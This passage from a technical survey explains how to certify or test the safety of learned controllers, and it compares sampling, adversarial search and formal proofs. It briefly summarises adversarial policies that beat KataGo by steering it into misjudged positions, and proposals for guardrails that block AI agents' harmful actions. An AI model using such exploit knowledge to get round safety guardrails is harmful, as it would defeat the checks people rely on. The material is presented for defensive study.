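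The test sampled starting states and disturbances uniformly from fixed ranges. The disturbances were up to three times as large as those in the paper's model of the car, but they were still random. Suppose a crash requires a disturbance in the worst tenth of its range at each of 20 steps. Random sampling would produce that sequence about once in 10²⁰ runs, whereas a worst-case analysis would include it.

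Xu and colleagues say that their controller has no formal guarantee. They chose sampling because reachability tools, which enclose all the states a run can reach, don't scale to the long horizons that tracking needs. Each simulated run took about 0.025 seconds, so 1,000 runs take about 25 seconds.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach extends the ranking argument to cases where the analyst fits something to the samples. Suppose an engineer measures 999 stopping distances and uses the longest as a safety margin. The next distance has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it, again because each of the 1,000 distances is equally likely to be the longest.

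The margin is a single fitted number, and one sample determines it. In a convex problem with d fitted numbers, at most d samples determine the solution, so a new sample violates the fitted conditions with an average probability of at most d / (N + 1), where N is the number of samples. With 999 samples and 20 fitted numbers, this bound is 2%. The sample size for the certificates of Kong and colleagues therefore depended on the number of weights in the last layer and not on the number of state variables.

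Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, fit two boundaries to sampled runs, one around a cautious safe region and one around a more generous region. They then generate states between the boundaries and train the controller further on them. Each region has a limit on the probability of a violation, and the two limits serve as lower and upper bounds. The guarantee assumes that all initial states are safe and that runs in deployment have the same distribution as the sampled ones.

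A conference abstract of the same work, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports these results:

| Task | Bounds after first phase | Bounds after further training | Bounds with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| Cart-pole | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.21 to 0.43 |

The second phase changes the controller, so the narrower ranges don't come from a finer analysis of the same one. Both ends of each range come from the same one-sided formula, with different counts of violations, so it isn't clear that the lower end is a lower bound on the failure probability. As printed, the formula also gives a bound of 0 when there is one fitted number and no violation, however few runs the analyst samples. The zero-failure formula shows that this can't be right.

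### Certificates for unseen tasks

A warehouse robot may have to work in buildings that its developers have never seen. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, treat each such environment as a task drawn from an unknown distribution. For success or failure outcomes, their method works as follows:

1. Draw n tasks independently and run the controller m times in each.
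2. For each task, compute a lower limit on the success probability that is wrong with probability at most β.
3. Count the tasks whose limit falls below the required success probability.
4. Use this count to solve an equation for ε. With confidence 1 − δ, the controller meets the requirement on at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks.

The equation allows a few of the individual bounds to be wrong, so the result is tighter than if all of them had to hold at once.

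The paper illustrates this with a robot that must take five steps along a track. It slips off with probability p at each step, and the tasks differ only in p. The success probability is (1 − p)⁵, so the true fraction of tasks that meet any requirement can be calculated exactly. With 250 tasks and 1,000 rollouts per task, the certificate stayed just below the true fraction at 99% confidence.

To see what limits the certificate, suppose that all 250,000 rollouts succeed. With β = 0.0001, the value in the paper's main experiments, each task's failure probability is at most 0.009. Solving the equation then certifies that about 94% of new tasks meet this bound.

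The quarter of a million clean rollouts come from only 250 warehouses, so they can't be treated as independent, which would give a tighter bound of 0.000012 on the average failure probability. If the robot always crashes in 1% of warehouses and never in the rest, its average failure probability is 0.01, but 250 randomly chosen warehouses will include none where it crashes 8% of the time. More rollouts in the same 250 warehouses wouldn't reveal the problem. Schnitzer and colleagues likewise note that bounding the outcome of a single run in a new task requires a fresh task for every rollout.

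They also tested the method on a grid with two slippery bridges, two simulated walking robots and a navigation task. The grid test used 200 tasks with 1,000 rollouts each. They estimated the true fractions from 10 million trajectories per environment. The certificates were below these estimates in every case, and closest to them where the controller was safest. The plotted certificates are averages over ten repetitions, so the results support the theorem but don't closely test the 99% confidence level.

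On the grid, the certificates were also tighter than those from an interval model of the environment built from the same amount of data. The difference was larger on a bigger grid, because the interval method divides its allowed error among more transitions.

### Searching for failures

Random testing uses most of its runs on starting states where the controller is unlikely to fail. Uesato and colleagues instead train a second network to predict the probability of failure from each starting state. The finished controller fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they train the network on data from earlier versions, which fail more often and, they assume, in similar ways. The search draws many starting states, runs the controller from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until it finds a failure.

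They tested this on five controllers in each of two simulated tasks. The table shows the median results.

| Task | Random runs per failure found | Guided runs per failure found | Random search time | Guided search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid standing | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

The guided times exclude training the predictor, which took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Random testing would need over 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one humanoid failure, which is more runs than the controller's entire training used. Repeating the starts that caused failures during training was often quicker than random testing. For one humanoid controller it found no failures, because the controller had learned to handle those starts but still failed from some others.

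The predictor can also speed up the estimate of the average through importance sampling. If the tester samples a dangerous area 100 times as often as usual, each failure there counts as 1/100 of a failure. Getting within a factor of three of the true average 95% of the time took 750 runs instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is poor, but a single estimate can be far too low. Suppose the predictor wrongly rates the earlier pocket as safe, and the tester therefore samples it 100 times less often than usual. Only one run in a million then starts there, and there is a 98.5% chance that all 15,000 runs miss it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they expect a predictor trained on weaker controllers to overestimate risk more often than underestimate it.

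### Attacks on Go programs

Go programs show that average performance can be far better than worst-case performance. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacking programs that beat it in over 97% of games, after training with less than 14% of the computation used for KataGo. These programs lose to human amateurs, but they beat KataGo by steering it into positions it misjudges, such as those with large circular groups of stones.

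*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go programs. Each partly worked against existing attacks, so the researchers trained new attackers against the defended programs. A "visit" is one step of a program's look-ahead search, and more visits make the program stronger.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
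| Training on known attack positions | 91% | 512 |
| The same, with a newer version of KataGo | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different network design (a vision transformer) | 78% | 65,536 |

The first defence reduced the original attacker's win rate to 0%. In the nine-round test, the defended program beat all but the last attacker in the series. A separately trained attacker also won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The defences increased the compute needed for attacks, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding a new one.

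*ResTNet* (2024) reports that a mixed network design greatly reduced one attack program's success rate, which had averaged 70.44%. Resisting a known attacker is weak evidence that the design would resist one trained specifically to beat it.

The same pattern appears in robotics. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) ran eight generations of attack and defence on a driving controller and a humanoid controller. New attacks beat earlier defences, and some later attacks targeted the defence itself. Each experiment was run only once, so the results show that this can happen but not how often.

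### What a search result proves

One failure proves that V is 1 at that start if the system has no randomness, but only that V is above 0 if it does. To get a tighter lower bound in the random case, the tester can run the controller again from the same start. If ten new runs all fail, V there is at least 0.74 with 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The original failure shouldn't count as one of the ten, since the tester chose the start because of it.

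The worst start is at least as dangerous as the one the search found, so the result is also a lower bound on the worst case. But a search that finds no dangerous start gives no upper bound, because it may not have tried the dangerous ones, as with the humanoid controller that passed every replayed start. An upper bound requires an argument about the untried states, such as a grid of tests combined with a proven Lipschitz constant.

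### The methods side by side

| Method | What the claim covers | What it assumes | What a pass proves | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rollouts, statistical model checking | Average over sampled starts | Independent runs, same distribution in use | The average failure probability is at most p, at a stated confidence | 1/p |
| Conformal prediction | The next run | The next run is like the test runs | A chance of at most δ of exceeding the threshold, averaged over test sets | 1/δ |
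| Scenario approach | A new sample | Independent samples, usually a convex fit | The fitted conditions hold except on a fraction ε, at a stated confidence | 1/ε and the number of fitted values |
| Multi-task certificate | New tasks | Independent tasks, same distribution in use | A fraction 1 − ε of tasks meet the requirement, at a stated confidence | Number of tasks, then rollouts per task |
| Adversarial search | The starts it tries | A system or simulator to run | Nothing about untried starts | Quality of the search |
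| Exact model checking | Every listed state | A correct finite model | The exact failure probability | Number of reachable states |
| Abstraction | Every state in the regions | A correct model, or valid intervals | V(s) ≤ U for every state covered | State variables, horizon, looseness |
| Certificate function | Every state covered by the proof | A correct model | V(s) ≤ B(s) for every state covered | State variables, finding a certificate |

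### When sampling is the better choice

Sampling is often the only option when there is no reliable model. Rollouts on the real machine include the effects of worn tyres, delays and anything else a model might leave out. Most bounds over all states need a mathematical description of these effects, or data and assumptions in its place.

Statistical testing is also the practical choice for systems with many variables. The heating example required 62 billion regions for only ten rooms, but a zero-failure test needs the same number of runs for the humanoid, which has 21 joints to control, as for a pendulum.

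If the starting distribution is fixed, the average may also be what the operator cares about. If a fleet of robots makes 100,000 trips per day with an average failure probability of at most 0.001, the expected number of crashes is at most 100 per day. The pessimistic bound of 0.06 from the robot example would only limit the expected number to 6,000. Both bounds may be correct, but the sampling bound is more useful for planning repairs or insurance.

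A pessimistic bound can also reject a good controller. For the bouncing ball, an analysis with rectangles gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the failure probability when the true value was 0. A thousand rollouts without a failure would have taken minutes and given a much better estimate of the average risk.

### When only a bound over all states will do

A test result can still give a useful bound after a limited change in the starting distribution. If no start becomes more than three times as likely as in the test, the average failure probability at most triples, so a bound of 0.001 becomes 0.003. But moving the warehouse's charging station beside the pillar makes the bad starts 1,000 times as likely, which raises the bound to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. A bound over all permitted starts wouldn't change, because it doesn't depend on how likely each start is.

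An adversary is the extreme case of such a change, because it looks for the start with the highest V. Uesato and colleagues point out that running the controller repeatedly from that start is the fastest way to produce a failure. KataGo's average over ordinary games did not protect it. *Position* (2025) describes the same problem in image classifiers, where defences tend to stop particular attacks and fail against others.

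Proofs also have an advantage when the allowed failure probability is very small, but only if the analysis is tight enough. An inductive invariant can show that the failure probability is exactly 0, which no number of rollouts without a failure can do. Small but nonzero probabilities are harder to prove because, as Marzari and colleagues note, worst-case methods can greatly overestimate the risk of rare events over long horizons. Proofs and testing may therefore both be unable to verify a limit of one failure in 100 million runs.

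### Combining proofs and samples

A tester can use a proof to decide where to sample. Suppose a proof based on an abstraction shows that 98% of starting states have a failure probability of 0 and leaves the other 2% undecided. If the tester spreads 3,000 rollouts over all starting states, only about 60 fall in the undecided part. If all 3,000 start there and none fails, the average failure probability in that part is at most 0.001 with 95% confidence. The overall average is then at most 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002, a bound 50 times lower than testing alone would give.

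Sampling only from the undecided part also makes the pocket easier to find. The pocket must lie in that part, and it contains 0.5% of the starts there, compared with 0.01% of all starts. The chance that 3,000 rollouts miss it falls from 0.74 to about 0.0000003.

Engineers can also sample before attempting a proof. A guided search may find a dangerous starting state in minutes and save hours of attempted proof. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map where an aircraft network gives unsafe advice, while a sampling-based method mapped about 90% of that region in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%. Engineers can use the faster map to decide where to retrain the network or refine the analysis, although it isn't a proof.

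A third approach is to prove safety and measure performance. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) lets a network propose actions to a controller that plans ahead. If the system behaves as the nominal model predicts, a theorem guarantees that it respects its constraints and converges to its target whatever the network proposes. The theorem doesn't determine how often the controller uses the proposals or how well they perform compared with full planning, so the paper bounds both averages by applying Hoeffding's inequality to results from independent test episodes.

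Sampling can also replace an exact calculation inside a larger method. *RECREG* either calculates the risk of an action exactly in a learned model of the environment or estimates it from simulated paths. The estimate requires about 74,000 paths to be within 0.005 of the exact value with 95% confidence. Any error in the learned model affects both results.

Verification can also compute an average without sampling error. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) proves lower and upper bounds on the probability that a network's output is safe when its inputs follow a known distribution. One test used a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. These bounds need no confidence level, but they still depend on the chosen distribution. In this test, they covered single decisions rather than whole landings.

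## What a certified bound takes for granted

Abstractions and certificate functions bound the risk in a model of the robot, and a program computes the bound. The bound can be wrong for the robot because the program miscalculates or because the model differs from the robot.

### Stopping a calculation too early

A model checker usually computes the probability of failure over unlimited time by value iteration. It starts by giving every non-failure state a risk of 0, then applies the recursion for V repeatedly. After n rounds the result is exactly the risk over n steps, so it approaches the unlimited-time risk from below. The checker stops when another round hardly changes the values.

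Suppose that at each step a robot stays in its current state with probability 0.999, fails with probability 0.0005 and leaves safely with probability 0.0005. It eventually leaves the state, and the two ways out are equally likely, so its true risk of failure is 0.5. Value iteration estimates this risk as 0.5 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ) after n rounds. If the program stops once a round adds less than 0.0001, it stops after 1,610 rounds and reports 0.40. The error is about a thousand times the threshold, and the program would wrongly accept the robot under a safety limit of 0.45.

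A smaller threshold doesn't solve the problem. In *Optimistic Value Iteration*, Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) note that the usual default, 0.000001, has no formal relation to the final error. If the robot stays put with probability 0.9999999 and the two exits are again equally likely, the first round adds only 0.00000005. A program that stops when the change is below the threshold stops immediately and reports a risk of almost 0, although the true risk is still 0.5. Value iteration converges quickly enough in most case studies, but researchers have found the problem in real ones as well as in constructed examples.

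The figure of 0.40 is still a valid optimistic bound, but it is a mistake to use it as a pessimistic one. It is also the correct risk over 1,610 steps, so guarantees with a fixed horizon don't have this problem. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) describes a case where the mistake matters. Its shield gives a learning agent a risk budget. The agent may take an action only if it can divide the budget among the possible next states so that each gets at least the lowest risk achievable from there. If value iteration puts that lowest risk at 0.4 when it is 0.5, the agent can enter the state with a budget that no behaviour can meet. The shield therefore uses proven upper bounds on the lowest risk.

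### Getting a true upper bound

Interval iteration runs a second calculation from above, starting with a risk of 1. In the example, the upper value after n rounds is 0.5 × (1 + 0.999ⁿ). At round 1,610 the two values are 0.40 and 0.60, so the program continues. It needs 9,206 rounds to bring them within 0.0001 of each other.

The calculation from above can get stuck if the model lets the system choose to wait forever. Waiting leads back to the same state, so the highest risk among the choices stays at 1 in every round, even if the true risk is lower. Tools avoid this by merging each group of states in which the system can stay forever, which takes extra memory.

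*Sound Value Iteration* computes its upper bound from the runs that are still undecided. After one round of the example, 0.0005 of the runs have failed and 0.999 are back where they started. The risk V must therefore satisfy V = 0.0005 + 0.999 × V, which gives the exact answer, 0.5, without further rounds. With several states, the undecided runs may be in any of them, so the method uses the highest and lowest values that such equations allow.

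Optimistic value iteration produces a pessimistic bound, despite its name. It runs ordinary value iteration, raises every state's value slightly to form a guess, and then runs another round on the guess. If every value falls, the guess is a true upper bound. Suppose iteration has reached 0.40 and the guess is 0.45. Another round gives 0.0005 + 0.999 × 0.45 = 0.45005, so the guess fails because the value rose. A guess of 0.55 falls to 0.54995, which proves that the risk is at most 0.55. This is the condition a supermartingale certificate has to meet, applied to a finite list of states. After a failed guess, the method improves the lower values and tries again. It doesn't need to merge states first, but a difficult model can require many attempts.

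### Rounding and software errors

Even a sound method can give an invalid bound when a computer rounds its numbers. If a program kept only three decimal places, an upper bound of 0.0504 would become 0.050 and wrongly appear to meet a limit of 0.05. Real programs keep about 16 digits, but rounding errors can add up over millions of operations. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, deals with this by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down, so both stay valid.

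Software can also contain ordinary mistakes. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report that the published instructions for sound value iteration have a small omission that causes problems in only 1 of 78 standard test models. They also found that one tool's version of interval iteration for expected rewards fails to converge on some inputs. Their own version of interval iteration for probabilities has a machine-checked proof that extends from the mathematics down to low-level code, including rounding, and it is about as fast as existing tools.

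Another option is to check each answer instead of the program that produced it. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, have the model checker Storm output a number x for every state. To confirm that these numbers are upper bounds, a separate checker applies the recursion once and verifies that none of them rises. In the waiting example, this requires x ≥ 0.0005 + 0.999x, so x must be at least 0.5.

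For a lower bound, the numbers must not fall, but this isn't enough, because giving every state a 1 would pass, even the state where the robot has left safely. The certificate therefore also lists each state's distance to the failure set, and a state may have a positive number only if its distance is finite. A robot that has left safely can never fail, so that state's number must be 0. The condition for the waiting state is then x ≤ 0.0005 + 0.999x, which gives x ≤ 0.5.

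An exact method, an approximate method with careful rounding, or both produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Interval iteration with normal rounding often produced invalid certificates. The checker uses exact fractions, has its own machine-checked proof, and usually takes less than 30 seconds for a model with a million states. Producing certificates is harder and usually timed out on models with more than 10 million states.

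These certificates apply only to the finite model. Chatterjee and colleagues haven't verified the software that turns a model description into a list of states and probabilities. With a neural controller, the intervals for its actions are also computed outside the checker. If the program that computes them used the misprinted softmax formula discussed earlier, the checker could accept a valid certificate for the wrong model.

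### When the model differs from the machine

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of tools that verify controllers together with their environments, includes a test in which two reasonable models lead to opposite verdicts. A neural network has to bring a pendulum's angle to between 0 and 1 radian within half a second and keep it there for another half second. According to Sasaki and colleagues, three tools proved in 2026 that the network succeeds from every permitted start. These tools assume that the network reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its action in between. A fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously, and it found a run that misses the target range. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues had already noted the disagreement in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025).

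Each verdict is correct for its model, and which one applies depends on how the engineer wires the controller to the motor. Both models simplify the physics by setting gravity to 1 and friction to 0, so a real pendulum would need a new proof.

The usual remedy is to add a margin for modelling error. In the robot example, splitting the regions lowered the bound for starts in A to 0.04, which is the bound for region A1 (0.2 × 0.2). If every probability in the model could be wrong by up to 0.02, the bound for A1 rises to 0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.048, which still meets the limit of 0.05, and the bound for A2 remains lower. With errors of up to 0.03, the bound for A1 is 0.23 × 0.23 ≈ 0.053, and the certificate no longer holds.

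A margin protects only against the errors it describes. One of the ARCH-COMP tests models a car whose acceleration can be off by at most 0.0001. The resulting proof doesn't cover a worn tyre that changes the acceleration by more than that, or a delay between the sensor and the motor. To choose a realistic margin, engineers need data from the place where the machine will work.

### Controllers that see through a camera

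Cameras make the modelling problem much harder. A car's state might be two numbers, but the controller receives an image, which also depends on the light, the weather and the background. No formula describes all the images that a given state can produce.

One response is to assume a limit on the error of the vision system, for example that its estimate of the car's position is always within half a metre. The proof then covers every error up to that limit, but a single misleading shadow can break the assumption. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, instead measure how often the vision system makes each error. They leave the images out of the model altogether:

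1. Divide the true states into small tiles.
2. Place the system in each tile many times, and record which position the vision network reports.
3. Compute a confidence interval for the probability of each report in each tile.
4. Build an IMDP from these intervals and the known controller and physics, and bound the risk.
5. Collect new data where the system will operate, and estimate how likely it is that the probabilities there still lie inside the intervals.

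The last step addresses changes in conditions, which most guarantees do not cover. Wider intervals are more likely to include the new conditions, but they loosen the bound on the risk.

One test used a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley and estimates its position from noisy images. When the car started at position 0.2 and at top speed, the bound on the probability of not reaching the goal within 200 steps was 0.0009. The goal is at 0.45 and top speed is 0.07 per step, so the car started about four steps away. The low bound is weak evidence about how the car would do from the harder starts at the bottom of the valley.

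In the other test, a robot has to reach a target whose position it senses imprecisely. All 1,000 runs in the original conditions succeeded, while the pessimistic bound on failure was 0.42. In four new datasets from these conditions, the estimated match between the data and the model ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. In ten environments with a systematic error in the robot's estimates, the match was 0, and the robot failed in 50% to 98% of runs.

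These ten cases were easy to detect, because the error was at least 2.45 units and the robot only had to get within 2 units of the target. The researchers left out smaller errors because they couldn't tell whether the model still applied. The test therefore provides no evidence about gradual changes, such as a lens that slowly gets dirty.

The overall match is also less cautious than it sounds. Peper and colleagues use the median over all tiles because some tiles have too little data for a reliable estimate. Nearly half the tiles could match poorly without affecting the median, but the guarantee needs every tile to match at once. If 576 tiles each match independently with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them match is only 0.3%.

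The construction of the IMDP has another weak point. The algorithm determines where a tile can lead by trying the controller only at the tile's corners. The network may act differently between them, in which case the model would omit a possible next state. In both tests the model included all the sampled runs, but this does not prove that it includes every possible run. The methods for bounding a network over a whole region would close this gap for the controller, but not for the vision network, whose inputs are images.

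### What the failure set leaves out

A proof covers only the harms included in the failure set. In the largest ARCH-COMP test with a successful proof, a four-rotor drone has to reach a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. The model has twelve state variables, but the requirement restricts only the height. A drone that held the right height while drifting sideways into a wall would meet the requirement.

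The failure set can also be too large. The test with nine networks that advise a pilot counts any vertical gap of 100 feet or less during the first ten seconds as a failure, although the aircraft start 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation. Some of the violations the tools found therefore happen at least 15 seconds before the aircraft could collide.

When it is unclear whether a state counts as a failure, including it in the failure set is safer than leaving it out, because an upper bound on the probability of entering a larger set also holds for any smaller set inside it. But each addition raises the probability that the analysis has to bound, so a controller may fail certification because of acceptable states.

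The failure set is at least explicit, so other people can read it and object. Engineers can also watch simulated runs classified as safe under the model and look for unacceptable behaviour. If they find some, they can add it to the failure set and repeat the analysis. This can reveal omissions, but it can't show that none are left.

### The largest systems with proofs

ARCH-COMP shows fairly well how far proofs about whole runs extend. Most of its tests have no randomness, so a successful proof means that failure is impossible in the model, from any permitted start and for the stated time. The comparison used the same 12 test systems in 2025 and 2026, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the verdicts hardly changed. The table shows some of the larger controllers.

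| System | State variables | Neurons in hidden layers | Time covered | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 5 s | Proved by all four tools |
| Steered vehicle | 4 | 500 | 10 s | Proved by three tools |
| Drone | 12 | 192 | 5 s | Proved by two tools |
| Docking spacecraft | 4 | 512 | 40 s | No proof for the full set of starts |

Of the systems in the comparison that have a proof, the drone has the most state variables. CORA needed 33 seconds for the proof. CROWN-Reach, which extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN to whole runs, had to split the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting range for each position and velocity was a hundredth of its original width. All three tools analysed the same controller, so the differences come from how tightly they enclose the possible states.

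Other results also depend on a small set of starting states. JuliaReach could verify the docking spacecraft after halving the range of starting speeds. CORA verified a cart-pole controller after shrinking the starting range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its original size, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. The cart-pole test lasts ten seconds and the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the analysis has to follow 500 decisions.

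No network in the comparison has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. Tools for checking single decisions handle far larger networks, but the repeated interaction between the controller and its environment is often harder to analyse. Proofs for random systems usually cover even smaller problems, because the number of regions grows quickly with the number of variables. The certificates that Kong and colleagues checked at every state covered systems with at most five variables.

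### Guarantees for general AI systems

Some researchers want to extend this approach from robots and aircraft to AI systems that can write programs, give advice or run experiments. The proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in the world model. In the terms used for robots, these are the environment, the complement of the failure set and the method for computing a pessimistic bound. The proof may bound the probability of harm rather than rule it out. AI could help write the model and find the proof, since people would only need to inspect the model and run a simple checker.

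Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, while the dangers people worry about most involve things nobody can model in enough detail, such as human bodies and societies. He adds that even a good model needs accurate measurements of the starting conditions, and that somebody who receives a machine with a proof attached would still have to inspect the machine to confirm that the proof describes it. Better theorem-proving programs don't answer these objections, which concern the proof's assumptions rather than the difficulty of finding it.

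Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be accurate if it is cautious. A model of a warehouse can assume that people may walk in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, without predicting where they will go. If the robot is safe against all of these movements, it is safe against the real ones. This works because the range of possible movements is narrow enough to plan for. It works much less well for an AI that advises millions of people. A model that allows every possible human reaction also allows disastrous ones, so the pessimistic bound would be close to 1 whatever the AI did.

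The approach is therefore more promising for systems that do a limited job in well-understood surroundings. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, led by Dalrymple, to develop the necessary tools and try them in particular industries.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a predictor that assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about how the world works, so it doesn't require one agreed world model. The predictor updates these probabilities as data comes in. Before an AI agent acts, the predictor computes a pessimistic bound on the harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the bound is too high.

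Suppose one of three hypotheses about a proposed action is true. The first has a probability of 0.90 and predicts harm with probability 0.001. The second has a probability of 0.08 and predicts harm with probability 0.1. The third has a probability of 0.02 and predicts harm with probability 0.9. The average risk, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis, is about 0.027, which would meet a limit of 0.05. But if the third hypothesis is true, the action has a 0.9 probability of causing harm. A cautious predictor uses the highest risk among the hypotheses that are still plausible, which is 0.9 here.

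One can use Ville's inequality, as with certificate functions, to decide which hypotheses are still plausible. Let π be the probability that the predictor initially gave the true hypothesis. If the data comes from that hypothesis, the expected value of 1 divided by its current probability never rises, so the chance that its probability ever falls below δ × π is at most δ. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.01, so all three hypotheses remain. If more data reduces the probability of the third to 0.005, the predictor can drop it, and the bound falls to 0.1. With 95% confidence, the predictor never drops the true hypothesis.

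This argument works even if the data points aren't independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next. But the true hypothesis must be on the list from the beginning. A longer list is more likely to include it, but also gives each hypothesis a smaller starting probability. If π is one in a million, the cut-off is 0.00000005, and almost any alarming hypothesis can stay plausible long enough to block useful actions.

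A realistic predictor would also have to be a large neural network that only approximates these probabilities, and the theorem doesn't cover the approximation error. The Bayesian models of Wicker and colleagues had the same weakness on a much smaller scale. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build such a predictor, called Scientist AI, and use it as a guardrail for AI agents.

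Every hypothesis also has to assign a probability to harm, so someone has to define harm in a way that a predictor can evaluate. Baheri and Wei could define it this way for tool-using agents because their test counted only a few sequences of actions in a file system as harmful. No comparable list exists for an AI that advises a government or designs a new drug.
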